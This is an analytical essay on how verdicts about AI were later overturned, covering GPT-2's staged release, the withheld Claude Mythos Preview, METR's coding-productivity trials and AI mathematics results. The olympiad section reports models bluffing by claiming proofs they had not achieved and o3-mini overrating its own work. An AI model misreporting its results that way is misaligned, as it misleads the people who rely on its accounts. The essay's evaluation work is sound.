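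Even if Zelikman was right about the threat, withholding the model was a poor defence against the people most likely to carry it out. Howard thought the most likely abuser was a foreign government, which could easily afford $100,000 for its own copy. Small organisations, some of which might have worked on defences, could not afford one. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review for *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output, so OpenAI was delaying countermeasures more than it was delaying copies.

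Other critics, including François Chollet, who created a popular machine-learning library, called the release a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. The digital-rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had let journalists try the full model while refusing access to academics, and had published a list of risks with no rigorous assessment. Lipton thought OpenAI might well have been both sincerely worried and seeking publicity. Its motives matter less than the harm to other researchers. Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia said that closed models hurt students and academics with few resources the most, and EFF feared that other companies would follow OpenAI's example.

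### The case for a precaution

OpenAI's defenders argued that the release should be judged by what OpenAI knew in February, when nobody could be sure how people would use the model. OpenAI researchers Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage said in a live discussion covered by VentureBeat that they had not been highly confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones. If the release is judged this way, the lack of visible misuse does not show that nine months' caution was a mistake.

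This defence is sound, but it could excuse almost any precaution. A good precaution needs a plausible estimate of the danger, acceptable drawbacks and some prospect of working. EFF's complaint about the missing risk assessment concerns the estimate of danger, and the copies give reason to doubt that withholding the model would work. The lack of reported misuse, especially after anyone could download the full model, is also some evidence against the larger fears.

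Many defenders of the decision to withhold GPT-2 cared more about the precedent than about the model. Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, asked whether researchers should wait until their work did harm before deciding how to handle such cases. Zelikman wanted the field to practise on a model with modest risks before it had to deal with a more dangerous one. Leahy still disagreed with much of OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2, but withheld his copy so that researchers would not learn to punish one another for being cautious.

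There was some early evidence that other developers were following GPT-2's precedent. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the largest versions of their text generator, Grover, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had not been very useful for GPT-2, because the work was so easy to copy, but might be useful as a precedent.

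### How the story changed after GPT-3 and ChatGPT

GPT-3 followed in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, both far more capable. People could then cite GPT-2 either as a model that had caused needless panic or as an early sign of these advances.

Researchers who study how companies release models tended to take GPT-2's staged release seriously. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, described it as an attempt to buy time to test for bias and prepare for misuse. The report recommended that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) noted that the release had been controversial but that some researchers still recommended the method. It also gave an example of how the method can fail. Stability AI planned to let people use its image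 generator online before releasing the model itself, but the model leaked after 12 days.

Companies mostly chose instead to test models before launch, add safeguards and then release them, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* observes. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an online service, which let it withhold the model while selling access to it. The Decoder's article also shows how the GPT-2 story became more definite as it was retold, since it opens by stating that OpenAI itself had declared the model "too dangerous to release".

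Jack Clark, who had defended the decision in 2019 as OpenAI's policy director, looked back on it in 2024. In the passages Willison (2024) quotes, Clark warned against using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present, and added that governments rarely give back powers once they have them. The episode had made Clark more doubtful about predicting particular harms, but he still supported the original recommendation that governments monitor the effects of AI more systematically.

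The cost of copying GPT-2 had also fallen sharply. Willison reported in 2024 that code by the software engineer Andrej Karpathy could train the smallest version in 90 minutes for $20. At best, OpenAI could have briefly delayed the spread of such models.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Three of Anthropic's co-founders, Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, had been credited on the GPT-2 announcement. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

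The Decoder compared the two decisions and found much better evidence for withholding Mythos Preview. The model had discovered thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model had produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Simon Willison, a software developer and commentator, acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but thought the caution was probably warranted this time.

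Delaying Mythos Preview also had a clearer purpose than withholding GPT-2, because software companies could repair the flaws before attackers had a similar model. In 2019, EFF had objected to OpenAI calling its GPT-2 decision "responsible disclosure", the practice of keeping a security flaw secret until its maker has fixed it. No manufacturer could fix society's vulnerability to fake news, so OpenAI had nothing to wait for. In the case of Mythos Preview, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that developers had already patched a set of Linux flaws that would have let an attacker take full control of a computer.

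The restriction was temporary. Anthropic later launched Claude Mythos 5 together with Claude Fable 5, a version for general use. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 limits what users can do to an unprecedented degree. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, so the decision to restrict it could still come to look overcautious, as OpenAI's did.

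### The attack on HAWK

Later evidence confirmed that the model could do more than find programming mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview had found a mathematical weakness in HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with help from one researcher who did not specialize in that kind of cryptography. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, and the designers withdrew HAWK from the competition.

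Outsiders could check this result far more easily than anyone could check how dangerous GPT-2 was. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by a cryptography researcher, says that anyone can run the published code against a weakened version of HAWK and see whether it works. The notes call the result very meaningful but add that the model combined known tools and invented no fundamentally new mathematics.

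The result is stronger evidence of the model's ability than of the harm a wider release would have caused. HAWK was not in use, so the attack endangered nobody, and Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about it in June. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, thought that only a modest step had been missing. Leiden University also reports that a person reached similar results later the same week, but not whether that person already knew of Anthropic's attack.

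## AI coding tools: the trial that found a slowdown

Researchers can time programmers with and without AI, whereas nobody could measure the danger of GPT-2 directly. The early results favoured the tools. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, became generally available in June 2022. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Sida Peng and colleagues asked programmers to build a web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could, and those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues then ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers. Those with AI completed 26% more tasks, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that junior developers made most of that gain, and that senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. Developers'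 own reports and AI models' rising scores on programming benchmarks also supported this favourable verdict.

In July 2025 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, published a randomised trial with the opposite result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that experienced programmers took 19% longer to do their work when they were allowed to use AI.

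### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. Domenic Denicola, for example, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported how long each took, including time spent on changes that reviewers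 asked for.

METR estimated the effect with a regression:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the error. A β of 0.174 means tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, because e^0.174 is 1.19. Including F adjusts for task difficulty. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be slightly harder.

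| | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers beforehand | −24% |
| Estimate by the developers afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

After dozens of hours of work with AI, the developers still believed that it had saved them time. Screen recordings suggest that the time went into writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them, even though developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and one developer wasted at least an hour on an AI solution before deleting it and starting again.

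### Why a small trial outweighed larger ones

A web server is a small, self-contained program, and AI models have probably seen many like it in training. Cui and colleagues studied real work, but they measured output by counts that AI can inflate, for example if developers using it split the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided both problems by timing real tasks that developers had defined before the coin flip. None of the six earlier studies in METR's comparison combined real tasks, experienced developers, a fixed measure of success and a model at least as capable as GPT-4.

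The trial also gave reason to distrust surveys in which programmers said they felt faster with AI, because its 16 expert developers had misjudged AI's effect on their own work by 39 percentage points. METR's result relied on self-reports too, but the developers were reporting the hours they worked rather than the effect of AI. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' reports and 25% by the length of the recordings.

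Becker and colleagues listed claims that their trial did not support: that AI fails to speed up most developers, that it would still fail with better models or more skilful use, and even that it slowed the developers in the trial on every task. They thought AI might help a great deal on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

The coverage left out most of these limits. InfoQ's *AI Coding Tools Underperform in Field Study with Experienced Developers* (2025) at least kept "experienced" in its headline. Fortune wrote that the developers had an average of five years of experience, but that was their time on one project, and most had been programming for over a decade. A year after the trial, Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026) still said in its headline that writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%, without specifying which developers or tools. That figure is also slightly off,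 because someone who takes 19% longer gets 16% less done per hour.

### Inexperience, familiar code and a small sample

Many programmers suspected that the developers didn't know how to use the tools. Nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor before. METR trained them, and found a similar slowdown among those with and without earlier Cursor experience. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. But a second developer, who had been slower with AI, later told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. Including him brought the estimated speedup for experienced users down to about zero. Two developers are too few to settle whether long practice helps, so this objection remains open.

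METR largely agreed with the objection that the developers knew their code unusually well. The slowdown was greater on the kinds of tasks they had often done before, and smaller when they needed to look things up. One developer thought AI had saved him three hours on a feature of the version-control system Git that he had never used. Familiarity therefore helps explain the slowdown, which is a reason not to apply the result to newcomers or new projects.

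lmorchard, a developer whose own experience contradicted the trial, objected to the "small sample, specific scenario". The sample was less of a problem than it looks for showing what happened to these 16 people, since each worked both with and without AI. It is a serious problem for generalising to other developers. When METR allowed for the chance involved in which developers took part, the confidence interval became somewhat wider, and its lower end had been only 2% to begin with.

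METR also considered whether the developers who relied most on AI had declined to take part because they would have had to work without it on half their tasks. Nobody gave this reason during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that it made him unlikely to join another such study. Another participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also warned that it would be a mistake to cite the result three months later, because newer models needed much less guidance.

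### The follow-up and the developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can edit files and run programs with little supervision. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed over 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data were too unreliable to show how much AI now helped. The estimates in the table are from METR (2026), and a minus sign means developers were faster with AI.

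| | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero. METR still thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than they had a year before, and that its estimates are probably too low. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also made it easier to refuse by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were keeping some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

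This distorts the result. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take two hours without AI. With AI, 60 of them still take two hours, but the other 40 take half an hour each. The developer is unwilling to do most of those 40 without AI, and submits only ten of them along with the other 60.

| | Total time without AI | Total time with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 tasks | 200 hours | 140 hours | −30% |
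| The 70 tasks submitted | 140 hours | 125 hours | −11% |

The coin flip is still fair, but it can only compare tasks that enter the trial, so even a very large trial would give an estimate near 11%. A second developer might have the same workload and finish every task in half the time with AI, but refuse to take part. The true saving for the two developers would then be 40%, but the trial's estimate would still be 11%. As the tools become more useful, the trial loses more people and tasks.

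Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest tasks, work without AI would look quicker than it was. Others ran an agent in the background while doing something else, which made it hard to measure how long the task took.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, put the overall time saving at 6% as measured and about 20% after adjusting for missing tasks and developers. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favoured AI, so the 20% shows how much selection could matter and is not a best guess.

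People misread the follow-up in both directions. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, states that the estimate for the original developers was "essentially unchanged", apparently because it misread an 18% decrease in task time as an 18% increase. The blogger at Birchtree recalled that the original slowdown had been "all over the place", but came across METR's February update only much later.

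### More code, but not much more software

Later studies used records of ordinary work, so they didn't need to find people willing to work without AI. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where all three work. Engineers who took up Claude Code or a similar agent from GitHub in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests (batches of changes submitted for review) than they otherwise would have. They already had older AI tools, so the 24% is only the gain from adding agents.

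*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared over 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. Adopting every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, was associated with 17.3 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), but only 1.3 times as much released software. In four large app stores, people used new apps no more than before.

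*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which covers 718 companies, also found smaller gains in finished work than in code written. After a company adopted agents, its engineers wrote 30% more code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of finished tasks did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase above 12%. Colleagues still had to check the additional code, and reviews took 49% longer, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*.

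None of these three studies assigned the tools at random, and developers may adopt a new tool when they have a lot to build. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. The studies also count kinds of output that METR had avoided because AI can inflate them. Still, all three found that agents increase the amount of code, and METR's follow-up suggests a speedup. The 19% slowdown therefore describes experienced developers using early-2025 tools on projects they knew well, and it is no longer a reasonable estimate even for such developers today.

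### Feeling faster

METR's more lasting result is that developers' impressions are not evidence of how much time AI saves. This result overturned part of the case for the early tools, whatever the tools can do now. But the 39-point gap between the time savings developers believed they got and those measured comes from only 16 people, and METR knows of no other study that has measured both in the same group.

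Developers' estimates have meanwhile grown. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question's wording. Both estimates can be true, because AI makes it quick to do things that were not worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a minor dataset. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have learned from the 2025 trial to distrust their impressions, or overcorrected.

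Another method uses a model's estimate instead of the developer's. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code and estimate how long each task would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which the researcher treats as a soft upper limit. This uncertainty also affects companies' claims that AI speeds up AI research, the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

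Nobody has yet measured how much time the agents of late 2026 save experienced developers on their own projects, compared with no AI. METR's newest design gives everyone the same task, so nobody can hold back the tasks that suit AI best. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those given Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those given the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Giving everyone AI probably made recruitment easier, but it means the pilot can only compare one model with another.

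*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, which finished in August 2026, did include a group without AI. Employees of an Indian IT company spent a day on set programming tasks. Some had no AI, some had a weaker model, and some could choose among stronger models. Hidden tests graded their code. This design can measure AI's effect on a day of short exercises, but not its effect on the work of someone who has maintained a million lines of code for five years.

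## AI mathematics: dismissed in 2025, accepted in 2026

METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down went out of date in about a year. Several 2025 verdicts on AI mathematics also lasted a year or so at most, though some were wrong from the start.

### Proofs instead of answers

Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer. By early 2025 they scored about as well as top human contestants in competitions such as the AIME, an American contest in which every answer is a number. A computer can mark these answers, but a correct number doesn't show that the working was sound. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) therefore used human markers to assess the models' working on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, all of which require proofs. Testing began within hours of the problems' release so that the models could not have seen solutions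 in training.

Each model tried each problem four times. All four judges had been on their country's olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection. Two of them marked each proof out of seven, giving partial credit. They had built the marking scheme from solutions on a mathematics forum, after checking that those solutions were correct.

None of the first six models scored above 5%. Petrov and colleagues later added five more, the best of which scored 30%. They also tried using models as judges. The table gives scores out of 42 for six of the eleven models.

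| Model | Score from human judges | Score from o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 2.0 | 19.3 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 |

OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs more than 20 times as many points as human graders did, and it gave its highest score to one of the worst models. A team that automated the grading would have reached the opposite verdict.

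Human contestants who fail usually know it, but the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Petrov and colleagues trace some of the mistakes to training that rewarded models for a final answer in a marked box. One model, QwQ, correctly found that the solutions to a problem included all the even numbers, but put only 2 in the box. Others checked a few small cases and stated that the pattern always held, which often gives the right number but isn't a proof.

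The unfavourable verdict was right about the models tested, but it soon began to become outdated. The updated DeepSeek-R1 scored six times as high as the original, though it was released after the olympiad and may have learned from published solutions.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes this as matching the world's best high-school students. Each company's model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Neither company had released its model. OpenAI said it had moved beyond training that rewards only easily checked answers. Google DeepMind had trained its model on more proofs and let it explore several approaches at once.

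Some of the improvement may not have needed a new model. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites a paper whose title describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as "capable of winning gold" at the same olympiad. In that paper, the model repeatedly checked and rewrote its own proofs. Petrov and colleagues had marked single attempts, which can be much worse than what a model could produce with a chance to revise.

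### The Apple puzzles

A more sweeping criticism had appeared in June 2025 in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple (Shojaee et al., 2025). The researchers tested models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved swapping checkers, rearranging blocks and ferrying people across a river. They compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that answer directly, such as V3.

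On small puzzles, the direct models matched or outperformed the reasoning models and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning delayed the collapse but that both kinds of model met "the same fundamental limitations".

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, attributed the models' failures to the test. The models had to list every move, and the shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks. At ten tokens (word fragments) per move, that list would run to over 300,000 tokens, more than the models could write. Yet 15 disks are not much harder to understand than five, because the same short rule solves both. The comment also pointed out that some of the larger puzzles had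 no solution, so the models were marked wrong for not solving them. It recommended accepting other forms of answer, such as a program that prints the moves, to distinguish "reasoning from typing".

These objections explain the zeros on the largest puzzles but not all the failures. Models also failed river crossings with three pairs of people, which can be solved in 11 moves. The Apple team had found a real weakness in how reliably models carry out unfamiliar procedures. But inferring a fundamental limit on reasoning was unsound even in June 2025, before newer models undermined the olympiad scores, because a long list of moves with one error scored the same as an answer that showed no understanding.

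### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems across more than 1,000 papers. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems that the site "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

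Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to The Decoder, "open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post after rivals, including Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, mocked it.

Weil's favourable verdict was false when he posted it, but the unfavourable one that replaced it also went too far. The episode showed only that OpenAI's staff had not checked their claim, and was no evidence that the model couldn't solve an open problem. Finding a forgotten proof in an obscure paper is also useful work, which specialists had failed to do. Yet Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet", and took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever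 fuzzier".

More careful people made the same mistake. Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, announced on Christmas morning 2025 that a language model had solved Erdős Problem 333. Within hours another user found that Erdős himself had settled it in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 of the problems that Bloom listed as open. It had new solutions to four and found solutions to another nine already in the literature.

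By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, which concerns divisibility. It was the first such solution to withstand scrutiny, and nobody could find an earlier proof. They had learned to make the problem sound easier than it was, because the model made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer. Barreto then used another AI tool, Aristotle, to check the proof's logic. Such a check can confirm that a proof is correct, but determining whether it is new requires a search of the literature.

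Anyone who had concluded from Weil's post that language models could only repeat known mathematics was wrong less than three months later, whether or not that view was justified in October.

### The unit distance problem

The next milestone was more important than Problem 728, which was minor. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured an upper limit. Mathematicians generally believed the conjecture. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before.

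This time OpenAI published comments from nine mathematicians alongside the proof. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) reports that Bloom was among them. Tim Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, mathematics' highest honour, wrote that he would have recommended the paper for a leading journal "without any hesitation". People improved on the result within weeks, and four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture.

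### Counting the failures

A single proof shows that a model can solve a hard problem, but not how often it does. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, complained in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists his other complaints: companies often don't disclose what the attempts cost, how much people steered the model, or how much of the solution already existed. Adamczewski and Bloom addressed most of these complaints by choosing 68 open problems in advance and giving every model $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the four other models solved none.

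Some developers have also disclosed how many problems they attempted.

| Attempt | Problems | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind-led team, January 2026 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind agent, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős, 2026 | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% |

The shares do not show a clean trend, because Bloom picked the 68 problems for their interest and difficulty, while OpenAI drew on most areas of mathematics. OpenAI's 372 results also include partial solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of them are full solutions, which would be about 6% of the problems attempted. A model that fails on nine problems in ten can still transform a field if it can try 4,000 of them. Each result took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which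 Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000.

OpenAI released the 372 results on 6 October 2026, in 722 papers. The most striking one concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had never excluded a strip of fixed width from the region where these zeros might lie. The model proved, in 199 pages, that none has a real part above 7/8. It also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so people need only confirm that the nine-line statement of the theorem expresses the intended claim.

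OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

That result on the zeta function was the record for six weeks. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's internal Claude models. According to djbinder, AI models, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December, which has no precedent in the history of science.

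Only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples, which a machine can look for by trying many cases. That makes it harder to argue, as sceptics once could have, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples like the unit distance result.

### FrontierMath, from 5% to 97.6%

Benchmark scores rose just as quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched FrontierMath in November 2024 with 300 unpublished problems, and the leading models solved under 2%. In July 2025 it added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems, each based on weeks of a mathematician's research and with an answer a computer could check. The best score was about 5%, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch had underestimated the pace of AI progress, as have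 most forecasts that were later checked against results.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. OpenAI had noticed more errors in the problems than it expected, and in June 2026, after an audit, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. The reference standard had been faulty for more than a third of the problems. Those errors hardly mattered while models scored 5%, but they would have made the original version useless for comparing models that score near the top.

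FrontierMath also grades only final answers, so a model can get credit without a proof. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

The nearest successor to the test by Petrov and colleagues is First Proof, in which experts mark written solutions to research problems. In June 2026 the best system solved six or seven of ten. Howlett (2026) reported this as a poor grade in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. In October, 30 reviewers marked a new batch without knowing who or what had written each solution. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got seven right for $36 in total, while ProofCouncil, a system built around Astra, got nine right for $1,888. The organisers deducted marks for wrong answers to discourage the bluffing that the olympiad judges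 had seen in 2025.

A system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, did far worse. It cost about $2,000 to run and made major errors in every solution it submitted. A mathematician who used only that system could reasonably have repeated the verdict of March 2025.

### Understanding and credit

In September 2026, before most of these results, 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They objected that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding, though they did not dispute that AI could solve major problems in many fields. When a person solved a famous problem, the proof almost always brought new methods, which others then discussed and simplified until students could learn them. The medallists argue that if companies produce true-or-false verdicts faster than anyone can digest them, solutions stop being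 a sign of insight. They also worry about students, who develop their skills on problems that AI can now solve first.

More than 7,000 people had signed within about a week, but not all mathematicians agreed. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the meaning of mathematical understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, is a human proof thousands of pages long that no individual can fully absorb. This is a fair answer to the idea that a proof is worthless unless one person can grasp it, but a weaker one to the complaint about speed, since mathematicians spent decades on that classification and OpenAI released 722 papers in a day.

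In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) takes a position between the two. He values the results and expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 could do many things with them, which he sees as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of the work. Some people already work this way. Wouter van Doorn, a customer-service worker who collaborates on Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he digests a model's proof and then writes a simpler and more general one. Bloom told the magazine that others post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read.

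The medallists' other complaint is that rushed announcements fail to credit earlier work. Reviewers for First Proof judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer reports recognising a favourite technique from his own papers in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He was "stunned" rather than aggrieved, and called the solutions "deeply creative". Reusing a known technique in an unexpected place is ordinary mathematical research and very different from GPT-5's retrieval of finished proofs, but it still depends on the people who invented the technique.

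Outsiders also find it hard to tell how much credit belongs to the people who ran the model. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the 372 problems.

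## What changed the verdicts: the cases compared

The eight verdicts took from a few months to 17 years to reverse. The table gives the time from the first strong verdict, or from the main evidence for it, to the evidence that overturned it.

| Case | First verdict | Evidence for it | What overturned it | Time | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | Searches can track flu (2008) | Correlation with official figures | Large overestimates, and a simple model that did better | 5 years | Service closed; search data modestly useful alongside official figures |
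| COMPAS | Scores beat officials' judgement (before 2016) | Research on other scores, and a 2009 study by the vendor | Unequal error rates by race | 7 years | Still in use; researchers distrust it for other reasons |
| Epic Sepsis Model | Gives early warning (2018) | Vendor's own test | Michigan's outside test | 3 years | New version predicts better; nobody has tested its effect on patients |
| Mammography software | Finds overlooked cancers (1998) | Manufacturer's studies | Studies of everyday practice | 9 to 17 years | New generation did well in a large trial; old one still discredited |
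| COVID-19 imaging | Near-perfect diagnosis (2020) | Tests on flawed image collections | Systematic reviews, and tests on new X-rays | Under 1 year | Still unfavourable |
| GPT-2 | Too dangerous to release (2019) | Hand-picked samples and OpenAI's fears | Copies, and no strong evidence of misuse | 9 months | Danger probably exaggerated; staged release still has defenders |
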